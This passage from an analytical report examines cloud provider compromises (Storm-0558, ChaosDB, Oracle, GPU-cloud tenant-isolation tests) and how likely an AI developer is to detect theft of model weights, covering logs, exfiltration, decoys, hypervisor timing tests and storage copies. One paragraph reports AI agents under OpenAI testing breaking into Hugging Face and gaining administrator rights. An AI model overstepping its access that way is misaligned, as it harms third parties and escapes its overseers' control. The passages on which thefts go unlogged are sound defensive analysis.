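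The change gave many more customers the log that State had used, but not State's ability to interpret it. Microsoft warned customers who fed the logs into their own security systems to expect up to ten times as much data. The new logs cover Microsoft 365, the company's office software, so they would not show a developer renting GPU machines on Azure who had read its checkpoints.

Late on 2 September 2024, a bug stopped some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents from uploading log data properly, and Microsoft permanently lost some of its customers' logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* explains that the bug appeared when Microsoft released a fix for a different fault in its log collection service. The affected logs included sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts in Sentinel, its security monitoring product.

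Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and began periodically restarting the affected agents or servers, which only partly worked. It notified affected customers privately. The notification, which Business Insider saw, dated the disruption to 2 to 19 September, but SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* says it ended in early October. Microsoft said the loss was unrelated to any security compromise. It told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back the change and informed every affected customer.

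A customer would have had trouble noticing the missing entries without being told, because a log with missing entries can look the same as one from a quiet week. A hash chain would not have revealed the gap. Forwarding the logs would not have helped either, because the faulty feeds included logs that customers had routed to Azure Monitor.

A tenant can detect some failures of this kind by creating a harmless event at regular intervals, such as reading a test file every ten minutes, and triggering an alarm if the matching log entry doesn't arrive. This would work well for a complete outage, but would be less reliable for the 2024 fault, which affected only some agents, because the test events might have passed through an unaffected one.

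### ChaosDB and the limits of a log review

In August 2021 two researchers at Wiz found a way into other customers' databases on Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. Microsoft had added notebooks, which mix code with charts, so that customers could analyse their data. Wiz's *ChaosDB* explains that a series of misconfigurations allowed one customer's notebook to reach other customers' notebooks and obtain the main keys to their databases. The researchers say they gained full access to the databases of several thousand customers, none of whom had made a mistake.

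Researchers reported the flaw in Azure Cosmos DB's Jupyter Notebook feature on 12 August, and Microsoft turned off the feature within 48 hours. According to Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021), the company began its investigation when it received that report. It compared the researchers' account with its internal logs, then searched for similar activity in the past and found no unauthorised access by anyone else.

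Microsoft told customers to replace their keys if the researchers' activity between 7 and 13 August might have exposed them. That was about 3,300 customers, or more than 30% of those using Cosmos DB, according to a Wiz spokesperson in TechTarget's *Researchers discover critical flaw in Azure Cosmos DB*. Wiz objected that many more could be at risk because the flaw had existed for at least several months and possibly years. Since February 2021, Microsoft had turned on the feature by default for every new database, so keys could have been exposed in a database's first three days even if the customer never used the feature.

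The disagreement is about how much a provider can prove by searching its own logs. Microsoft said customers it had not notified could assume there was no evidence that anyone else had obtained their main key. That is reassuring only if the logs cover the whole period of the flaw and record the relevant step. Microsoft did not say how far back its logs went. A stolen key also kept working until the customer replaced it, so an intruder could have taken one in March and used it in July, when the access would have looked much like the customer's own.

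Customers who had already enabled diagnostic logs could do a limited check themselves by looking for unfamiliar network addresses among the requests to their databases. Other customers had to rely on what Microsoft told them.

Microsoft gave a better account of a later flaw in the same feature. Microsoft (2022) said that it had introduced the bug on 12 August, finished fixing it on 6 October, and examined log data for the entire period. It explained that an intruder would have had to guess a 128-bit random number within an hour, which would have caused a very large number of failed requests, and said that it found no such pattern. Customers still could not see the logs, but they knew what Microsoft said it had looked for and over what period.

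### Oracle's disputed breach

In March 2025 an unidentified person began offering data for sale online, claiming to have stolen it from Oracle's cloud servers. Oracle first denied a breach. *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*, a Reuters article citing Bloomberg News, reports that Oracle then told some customers a hacker had entered a computer system and taken old login credentials. Oracle also told them that the FBI and the security firm CrowdStrike were investigating.

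According to an account quoted in SecurityWeek, Oracle allegedly learned of a possible breach in late February and removed the intruder in early March, around the time of the first ransom demand. Customers told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that Oracle was informing them only verbally. heise online's *Oracle intrusion* reports that Oracle eventually emailed customers, more than two weeks after the leak became public. If the alleged dates are right, the email came more than a month after Oracle first suspected a breach.

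Oracle said in its email that nobody had breached Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud platform. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* quotes Oracle describing the source as "two obsolete servers that were never a part of OCI". Oracle said the hacker could not have used the passwords on those servers to enter customers' systems, because the passwords were encrypted or hashed. Beaumont suggested that the servers belonged to Oracle Classic, an older set of cloud services, and that Oracle was using the product names to avoid admitting that its cloud had been breached.

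The stolen data was the best evidence against part of Oracle's account. Oracle told customers that the old system was last used in 2017, but Tech Monitor reports that the attacker shared data from late 2024 and posted more from 2025. This makes it hard to believe that the servers had been idle for eight years. The data does not show that the intruder entered OCI or any customer's machines.

Customers could have compared the published samples, which the thief had selected, with their own lists of users, but they had no comparable way to check Oracle's statement that the intruder had gone no further. A developer should therefore make sure its contract covers every system where the provider keeps the developer's credentials, including old systems sold under another name.

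### Tests of 25 GPU cloud providers

It is unclear whether any GPU cloud had a confirmed provider-side compromise in 2025 or 2026. Nanos and colleagues describe a related case at Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face detected the attack on 13 July, four days after it began. About a week later, OpenAI found out what its agents had done. By the time OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

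The tests that Nanos and colleagues ran from April to July 2026 give a good idea of what can go wrong at GPU clouds themselves. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, rates these providers in a ranking called ClusterMAX. The researchers tested 25 providers and 32 clusters in depth and examined many others more lightly. They mostly worked from inside machines that the providers had lent them, so they saw what a tenant could reach. They looked for wrong settings and for known flaws that providers had not fixed, some of them public for more than three years, but did not try to discover new flaws.

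One provider gave a customer a monitoring dashboard that showed the customer's four servers and another tenant's machine. The customer reported this, kept investigating, and found that the dashboard used a credential that could read every tenant's logs and metrics, because the provider had separated tenants only in the display. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

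The credential gave access to details such as each tenant's GPU usage, directory sizes, and project names. A rival could have used these to follow a training run's progress, but not to copy the model. The affected tenants would probably not have noticed, because the requests went to the provider's monitoring system, not to their machines.

Other faults were in InfiniBand, a type of network that connects GPU servers during training. Providers divide it into partitions so that tenants cannot see one another's machines. In a test that apparently dates from November 2025, the researchers found an old default partition still active at one provider and could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. On another provider's cluster, the researchers could see 80 machines on the network from their four servers, but those servers failed a basic test of their connections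 to one another.

That second provider also confirmed that a single key it held gave root access to every server in the cluster without a password. It had explained another missing safeguard by saying that it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it finished commissioning it, so it may be more careful with paying customers. A tenant could look for logins with such a key in the operating system's log if it forwards the entries before someone with root access can delete them. If several engineers shared the key, the log would not show which of them had logged in.

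Some providers left BMC networks open, which let the researchers view information about other tenants. On at least one server, the provider also left a path from the tenant's operating system to the DPU, the card that is supposed to keep tenants apart. If a tenant used that path to alter the card's software, those changes could remain when the next tenant arrived. The researchers checked only a handful of providers for this fault.

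The worst case involved a provider that ran several tenants on a shared Kubernetes control plane and used software more than two years out of date. The researchers set up two tenant accounts and showed that they could use one to run their own code in the other. Another company on the same system was selling access to AI models, and an intruder could have read its customers' prompts or changed the answers. The researchers followed up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the problem.

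### Who heard about the results

Nanos and colleagues say they reported all their findings to every provider that had given them a cluster. They contacted a provider's current and prospective customers and its investors only if the provider was slow, unresponsive or hostile. They do not say whether the other providers told their own tenants. The banks and the intelligence agency may therefore never have learned that another customer could read their metrics.

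The researchers gave providers a 90-day deadline, and all of them met it. The researchers checked some fixes themselves and accepted written confirmation of others. They don't name the providers with serious faults, so a developer can't look up whether its host was one of them. It would have to ask the host whether it took part in the tests, what the researchers found, and whether it has searched its logs for anyone else who used the same weakness.

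The results also don't show how common each fault is. The researchers don't say how many providers had each one, and companies that agree to lend a cluster for a public ranking may differ from those that refuse. A provider might also prepare such a cluster more carefully than usual or, like the one that rushed, less carefully.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells research on the industry, published the article for paying subscribers, and used it to promote its free auditing tool and the next edition of its ranking. Providers have an interest in playing such results down. In April 2026 one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about visible machines, saying it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

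### Weaknesses and intrusions

Wiz's researchers proved that they could take other customers' database keys, and the SemiAnalysis team proved that it could read other tenants' metrics, but neither team showed that an attacker had already done so. There is evidence of an actual intruder in the Storm-0558 and Oracle incidents, although Oracle disputes how far its intruder got.

To find out whether anyone had already used the shared monitoring credential, the provider would have to search its records of requests to the monitoring system from the whole period when the credential worked. The search may find nothing because nobody misused the credential, because the provider did not log those requests, or because it had deleted the logs. A tenant should ask which of these applies before accepting the result.

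| Case | What failed | Who noticed | Evidence that helped | Time before discovery | What customers could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Signing key and token checks | A customer | Log of mailbox access | About a month for the email; perhaps two years for the key | Access to their own mail, if they had paid for the log |
| Microsoft log loss, 2024 | Log collection | Microsoft | Not stated | 3 days | Very little, since the entries were missing |
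| ChaosDB, 2021 | Separation between customers' notebooks | Outside researchers | Their own tests | At least several months | Unfamiliar addresses, if they had diagnostic logs on |
| Oracle, 2025 | Older login servers | Oracle, allegedly; the public learned from the thief | Samples of stolen data | Not established | Whether the samples matched their own users |
| Tests of GPU clouds, 2026 | Separation between tenants | Outside researchers | Their own tests | Not established | Not described |

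### Compromises that never reach the record

The known cases are a biased sample because they include only compromises that someone detected. They overrepresent methods that leave evidence where someone is looking.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Say that intruders steal data from cloud customers 20 times, 10 times through the storage API and 10 times directly from the provider's disks. Half of the API thefts come to light, because some customers log their reads, but only one in 20 of the disk thefts does. On average, the public would hear about

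10 × 0.5 = 5

API thefts and

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

disk thefts. Somebody who counted the known cases would conclude that API thefts were ten times as common, when the two were equally common.

The record of known incidents also makes recent years look safer than they were, because some compromises take years to discover. Attackers may have stolen Microsoft's key in 2021, but any list of known incidents would have omitted the theft until June 2023.

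The record also leaves out some of the providers' successes. A provider that catches an intruder within an hour may tell only the affected customers, under a contract that keeps the details private, so outsiders hear mostly about the failures that a customer, a researcher or a thief made public. Microsoft's failure to catch both Storm-0558 and ChaosDB therefore does not show that providers miss most intrusions.

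For model weights, the most important bias in the known cases is that what the thieves did next could expose them. Storm-0558 had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's own service to get any email, and each use risked setting off an alert. Oracle's intruder wanted money and advertised the data. Someone who stole a finished model could run it on their own machines without contacting the provider or the developer again, and a government that wanted the model for its own use would have no reason to tell anyone.

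## Whether a developer would notice four kinds of compromise

If a thief copies a finished model and never contacts the provider again, the developer can learn of the theft only from traces of the copying. Some system has to record the copying, the record has to reach the developer, and someone has to keep it until somebody checks it. Whoever checks it has to recognise that something is wrong.

Each step counts only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of noticing is a product of conditional probabilities. Let R mean that a system recorded the event, D that the record reached the developer, K that someone kept it long enough, and W that a person or program recognised it as wrong. Then

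P(noticed) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(K | R, D) × P(W | R, D, K).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D | R) is the probability that a record reaches the developer given that it exists. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Case | Recorded | Delivered | Kept | Recognised | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| The developer keeps its own copy of the log | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.216 |
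| The developer hires better analysts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| Better analysts, but nothing records the event | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

In the starting case, the developer has about a one-in-nine chance of noticing, even though most events are recorded and most records arrive. Better analysts triple that chance, but they make no difference in the last row because they have nothing to analyse.

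The developer's chance of noticing is also zero if the provider has a record but never shares it, unless the provider spots the problem itself and sends a breach notice. The developer can at least negotiate for access to that record, which would be impossible if nobody had made one.

Several records are more likely to expose an event than one. If one record would expose it with probability 0.108 and a second, independent record with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.108) × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.29. But two logs on the same server are rarely independent, because an intruder with root can stop both.

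Even organisations that run their own systems often hear about an intrusion from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on the Google-owned security company's investigations in 2025. Victims discovered the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. A developer on rented machines runs fewer of the layers where evidence appears, so it would probably find less by itself.

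### When the logs run out

Suppose an intruder gets in on day 0, somebody discovers the intrusion on day 200, and the logs last 90 days. The oldest surviving entry dates from day 110, so the logs for the first 110 days are missing unless the tenant kept a copy. Those logs would have covered the break-in and possibly the theft.

Two hundred days is long for an ordinary intrusion but not for espionage. According to Mandiant, the median intrusion in 2025 went undiscovered for 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a group with suspected links to China that went undetected for 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM is the group's main backdoor, a program that lets intruders return. In many cases the logs had expired, so investigators couldn't establish how the group first got in.

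The table applies the same subtraction to those figures, with CoreWeave's seven-day limit for logs other than audit logs as a comparison.

| Days until discovery | Days missing from a 90-day log | Days missing from a 7-day log |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 122 | 32 | 115 |
| 200 | 110 | 193 |
| 393 | 303 | 386 |

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and forwarding hypervisor records to central storage. A developer can keep every log it receives for that long, but on a hyperscaler's virtual machine only the provider can forward the hypervisor records. The developer's archive may therefore go back years and still contain nothing about the host.

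### Operating-system logs and provider keys

On bare metal, the developer decides what the operating system records. Linux can log every login, every program that starts and every attempt to open a chosen file. The server should immediately send each entry to a system outside the provider. An intruder with root access can then stop the logging but can't delete entries already sent.

Mandiant also advises setting an alert for a log that stops unexpectedly. On a large cluster, the alert should also check whether the server is still training, because there are several server failures a day and a failed server sends no logs. A server that has stopped both training and logging has probably crashed. If it is still training but has stopped logging, somebody should investigate at once.

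Logins with the provider's keys are among the easiest events to recognise. An SSH server can record the fingerprint of the key used in each login, which is a short hash that identifies the key. The developer can ask the provider which keys its engineers hold, set an alert for each one, and check every login against a repair ticket. If the developer controls the cluster's operating system, it can also remove those keys, so that any login with an unknown key raises an alarm.

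The same logs work inside a hyperscaler's virtual machine, but they only cover activity above the hypervisor, so they can't show a hypervisor administrator reading the machine's memory. On bare metal, they similarly don't cover activity in the firmware, the BMC or the DPU.

### Outbound traffic

Model weights are large, so a developer might hope to notice someone copying them out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours.

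| How the thief sends 2 terabytes | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |
| Spread evenly over 30 days | About 6 megabits per second throughout |

At the higher speeds, the transfer could finish before anyone had read the alert. A useful defence therefore blocks unapproved destinations in advance and tracks how much data leaves over days and weeks. If the alarm goes off at 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who stays just below that limit needs about 20 days to take the whole model. A training cluster seldom needs to send terabytes to an unfamiliar address, so such a limit should cause few false alarms once the developer has listed its own backup locations.

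The limit works only for traffic that passes through the tenant's monitor. A copy taken from the storage backend travels over the provider's own network and bypasses the monitor, however long the transfer takes. Data also bypasses the monitor if a hypervisor, DPU or BMC sends it through its own connection.

A provider could watch those connections itself. Yoder and colleagues say that the management addresses of network appliances should normally contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer, and they recommend treating other outbound connections as very suspicious. The same rule seems sensible for BMCs and storage servers, and a developer could ask whether its provider applies it.

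### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is something that no honest user or program needs, so any use of it deserves attention. For example, a developer could put a file with a tempting name beside its checkpoints, turn on read logging in the object store and set an alert for that file. Suspicious reads are usually hard to pick out of a log, but a read of the decoy would be easy to recognise. The developer would have to exclude its own backup jobs and security scans from the alert, and tell enough of its staff about the decoy to avoid false alarms.

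A decoy credential might reveal that someone has copied the provider's disks. A decoy file wouldn't, because the storage interface never receives a request to read it. The developer creates a password or API key that opens nothing valuable, puts it where an intruder would find it, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. The copying may leave no record that reaches the developer, but a later attempt to log in would set off the alarm. If the login system runs outside the provider, the intruder can't easily delete the record of that attempt.

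The BRICKSTORM cases show that at least some spies collect credentials and use them. Yoder and colleagues found signs that the intruders had automatically extracted every credential from one victim's password vault. In another case, the intruders logged in with credentials that appeared in a script they had read earlier. A decoy among those credentials might have exposed them long before 393 days had passed.

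A thief who wants only the weights has less reason to try a decoy password stored beside them. Decoy credentials take so little effort to set up that they are still worth using, but an unused decoy is only weak evidence that nobody has copied the model. It is unclear how often decoys expose provider-side intruders in practice.

### Timing tests for hypervisor inspection

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and examine its memory, a practice called introspection. Security teams use it to study malware. Introspection takes time, and researchers have tried to detect the delay from inside the virtual machine.

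Tuzel, Bridgman and Zepf (2018) tested this idea on Xen, an open-source hypervisor, which they modified so that they could turn inspection on and off. They used several kinds of test:

- To detect a hypervisor that intercepts certain instructions, the virtual machine timed those instructions. It used either a hardware clock or a race between two threads, in which one thread counted while the other ran the instruction.
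- To detect interception of memory access, it timed its own reads and looked for the large delay that occurs when the hypervisor takes over.
- To detect silent reading, it removed a small piece of data from the processor's cache, waited, and read the data again. A fast second read suggested that something else had read the data in between and brought it back into the cache.

*Who Watches the Watcher?* (Tuzel, 2018) concludes that a virtual machine could "reliably determine" whether somebody was accessing its instructions or memory abnormally. That seems too strong for work described as a first look. The slides give no error rates and leave automatic classification to future work. The researchers also warn that some reads may bypass the cache and that newer processor features reduce the delays.

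Cosseron, Rilling and Quinson (2025) give more useful measurements in *Mitigation of the impact of Virtual Machine Introspection Pauses on Multi-core Virtual Machines*. All the processor cores of a virtual machine should agree on the time. Their program read the clock on every core at once and measured the gap between the highest and lowest readings. If the hypervisor paused one core, its reading came late and the gap grew. Their work concerns malware analysis, but a tenant could use the same effect for defence.

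In 10,000 measurements without inspection, the median gap was 26,900 clock ticks, or roughly 10 microseconds. With inspection it was 2.13 million ticks, about three-quarters of a millisecond and 79 times as long. But individual readings overlapped, since the largest gap without inspection was 606,000 ticks and a quarter of the gaps during inspection were below about 100,000. A tenant would therefore need a long series of readings to tell whether inspection was happening.

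A second test compared how much work each core completed in 10 milliseconds. The difference was much less clear, with a median gap of 479,000 counts without inspection and 640,000 with it.

The conditions also favoured detection. The virtual machine had four reserved cores on one Intel i7 processor and was otherwise idle. The inspection software followed its activity continuously, whereas an intruder who copied the memory once would cause fewer pauses, or perhaps none. The researchers give no false alarm rate for a busy machine.

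Delays can also have innocent causes, such as other customers' virtual machines competing for the same processor. The processor time a virtual machine loses this way is called steal time. *Platform-Agnostic Steal-Time Measurement in a Guest Operating System* (2018) describes a way to estimate it by running a small program whose normal duration is known and measuring how much longer it takes. Netflix has used steal time to decide when to replace a virtual machine. A developer could measure it alongside an inspection test to rule out competition from other customers as the cause of a delay.

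The best published error rates are for a related problem, detecting other tenants who spy on a tenant through the processor's shared cache. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets the targeted tenant do this. The tool repeatedly times access to a small area of memory that holds secrets. A fast classifier looks for suspicious patterns, and a slower one checks its alarms.

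| Test | Attacks detected by the fast classifier | False positive rate of the fast classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One server with an Intel Xeon processor | At least 99.72% | At most 0.13% |
| AWS Fargate, a service for running containers | At least 98.63% | At most 0.83% |
| 12 hours of data without attacks | Not applicable | 0.02% |

The fast classifier makes about 100 decisions a second, so a false positive rate of 0.02% produces one false alarm every 50 seconds, or 1,728 a day for a single container. The slower classifier removed nearly all of them, with a false positive rate of zero in most tests and 0.09% in the worst. A cluster with thousands of servers would need that second check.

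These rates don't carry over to a malicious provider, because Daneshmand and colleagues assume the tenant can trust the provider. The tool also monitors only a small area, normally 8 kilobytes and at most 512. The weights of the trillion-parameter model are almost four million times that maximum, so such a tool could not cover a whole checkpoint, though it might guard the key that encrypts one.

All of these tests ran on ordinary processors rather than GPU servers. During training, most of the weights are in GPU memory, where tests of the main processor's cache would not detect a read. A developer could run timing tests as an experiment, but a normal result wouldn't be evidence that nobody has inspected its machine.

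### A misused staff account

Of the four kinds of compromise, a developer is most likely to notice a misused staff account, because staff-access records are meant to show such misuse. Google's Access Transparency log is fairly strong on recording, delivery and retention, outside the listed exclusions.

The developer is most likely to fail at recognizing the compromise, because an insider can wait for a genuine support case to justify the access. The developer could still check whether the access fits the fault, since a broken network card, for instance, is a poor reason to open a checkpoint.

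AWS keeps the log of administrative requests and does not deliver it to customers, so only AWS can notice an unusual request.

At a bare-metal neocloud, the first signal is likely to be an entry in the developer's own log showing a login with a provider key. Provider logins should be rare on such a cluster, so the developer can check every one. The log is a less reliable record of what happened next, because the engineer who logged in may have root and could then stop the log.

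If the developer has removed the provider's keys, someone who misuses a staff account has to work from beneath the operating system, perhaps by restarting the server through the BMC. The developer then sees an outage instead of a named login. Removing the keys is probably still worthwhile, because it takes away the easiest route and a restart interrupts the job. But the developer's log will probably show fewer signs of provider activity afterwards, malicious or not.

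### Altered host software

If someone changed the hypervisor beneath a hyperscaler's virtual machine, the developer would probably receive no record of it, and the change could happen without an outage.

The BRICKSTORM intruders did something similar on VMware vCenter, which many companies use to manage their own virtual machines. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders had added code to vCenter's web server to steal administrators' passwords, entirely in memory and without having to restart anything. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, adds that commands typed on the management server itself are not sent to a remote log. The companies that owned these systems had full rights to inspect them but still took more than a year on average to find the intruders.

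A cloud tenant has no such rights. It could try to infer what software is running beneath its virtual machine, and *Hyperprobe* describes an early attempt to determine the host kernel's version from inside one. But the version number changes with every legitimate update, and an intruder could leave it unchanged. Confidential computing protects the tenant better because it keeps an altered hypervisor from reading the protected memory even if nobody notices the alteration.

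Bare metal has no provider hypervisor, so the software of concern is the operating-system image and any agent the provider installs. A developer that built its own image can record the hash of each file and check the files on running servers against that list. It should run this check from a separate, trusted system at least occasionally, because an altered operating system can return false data about its own files.

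A provider's agent is harder to judge because a security agent normally reads files, watches programs and sends data to the provider, much as a malicious version would. The developer can log the agent's version, the addresses it contacts and how much it sends. If an agent that usually sends a few megabytes a day starts sending gigabytes, the developer has a good reason to disconnect it. But a version that steals only a key might send too little to stand out.

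### Altered firmware

Altered firmware is harder to notice on both kinds of machine, because most of the evidence is in components that only the provider can inspect. On a hyperscaler's virtual machine, a developer who uses confidential computing could detect unapproved processor or GPU firmware through attestation. Otherwise, the provider's own checks would have to detect the change first.

On bare metal, the developer may see the server restart while somebody installs the firmware, but would have to distinguish that restart from the several others that happen every day.

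The developer can also compare its servers with each other. A cluster contains hundreds or thousands of nearly identical machines, so a server with an unusual firmware version, start-up time or set of devices stands out. Mandiant recommends ranking other kinds of data to find outliers in a similar way. The method would catch a careless intruder or a mistake by the provider. It wouldn't catch altered firmware that reports the expected version, or a change made to every server in the same way.

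An altered DPU could copy network traffic without any visible change on the server. The developer's monitor counts only the traffic that the server passes to the DPU, so it would miss any copies the DPU sends out.

A provider that regularly saved images of its BMC and DPU software could search them for malware that intruders had since removed. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had already removed their malware, and investigators found it only in backups. A developer could ask in its contract for the provider to save and search these images, as this doesn't require the provider to reveal anything about other tenants.

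### A copy taken from the storage backend

The BRICKSTORM intruders also showed how quickly someone can copy a running machine's disk from beneath it. In a sample log from Yoder and colleagues, the intruder starts cloning a virtual machine at 03:37. The clone is ready at 03:42 and gone by 04:06. The original machine was a domain controller, which holds a company's login data, and probably had security software. The intruder never switched on the clone, so any security software copied with it didn't run.

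The clone left entries in the management server's log. Mandiant says that records from the virtualisation layer are now the only way to detect this kind of copying. The victims could read those records because they ran the system themselves. In a rented cloud, the equivalent records belong to the provider.

Yoder and colleagues tell investigators to find each disk clone and confirm that somebody intended it. The provider can find the clone but may not know whether the tenant wanted it, while the tenant would know at once but can't see the record of it. Notifying the tenant of every copy of its disks, including those the provider makes for its own purposes, would let the tenant identify any it didn't want.

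At a hyperscaler, the developer could notice a compromise through up to three logs: the audit log, the staff-access log and the key-use log. A thief who already has a working key, or who uses one of the provider's automated systems, could avoid all three.

At a bare-metal neocloud with a shared file system, the developer may have no record of the compromise. Its operating-system logs cover only its own servers, its traffic monitor records nothing, and the storage software's logs belong to the neocloud or the storage supplier. The probability of delivery is then zero, and even an excellent security team at the developer would not change that. The neocloud might notice an odd login to a storage server, but a transfer of 2 terabytes could look like routine work to replace a failed disk.

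If a developer encrypts data before uploading it, a thief must also steal a key to open the copy, and the developer may notice that theft, though it is no more likely to notice the copying itself. Carrera recommends the same approach for companies' most sensitive virtual machines, with the keys on a separate server so that an intruder can't open a cloned disk.

The table assumes that the developer has turned on the optional logs, sends copies outside the provider, and reads them.

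| Compromise | Machine | Likely first signal | Who holds it | What would remain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused staff account | Virtual machine at a hyperscaler | Staff-access entry or approval request; on AWS, an unusual administrative request | Tenant; on AWS, the provider | Whether the stated reason was true, and how much the person copied |
| Misused staff account | Bare-metal neocloud cluster | Login with a provider key, or an unexplained restart | Tenant | Work through the BMC, and anything done after the log stopped |
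| Altered host software | Virtual machine at a hyperscaler | Alert from the provider's own monitoring | Provider | The change itself and any reads of unprotected memory |
| Altered host software | Bare-metal neocloud cluster | File that differs from the tenant's image, or unusual traffic from an agent | Tenant | Changes that deceive the operating system's own tools; small thefts by an agent |
| Altered firmware | Virtual machine at a hyperscaler | Failed attestation, or the provider's firmware check | Tenant with confidential computing; otherwise the provider | Changes to the BMC and DPU |
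| Altered firmware | Bare-metal neocloud cluster | Unexplained restart, or a server that differs from the others | Tenant | Firmware that reports the expected version; traffic copied by the DPU |
| Copy from the storage backend | Virtual machine at a hyperscaler | Unexpected key request or staff-access entry | Tenant or its external key manager | Reads with a working key or through automated systems |
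| Copy from the storage backend | Bare-metal neocloud cluster | Unusual login to a storage server | Neocloud or its storage supplier | Probably the whole copy, unless the holder of the log tells the tenant |
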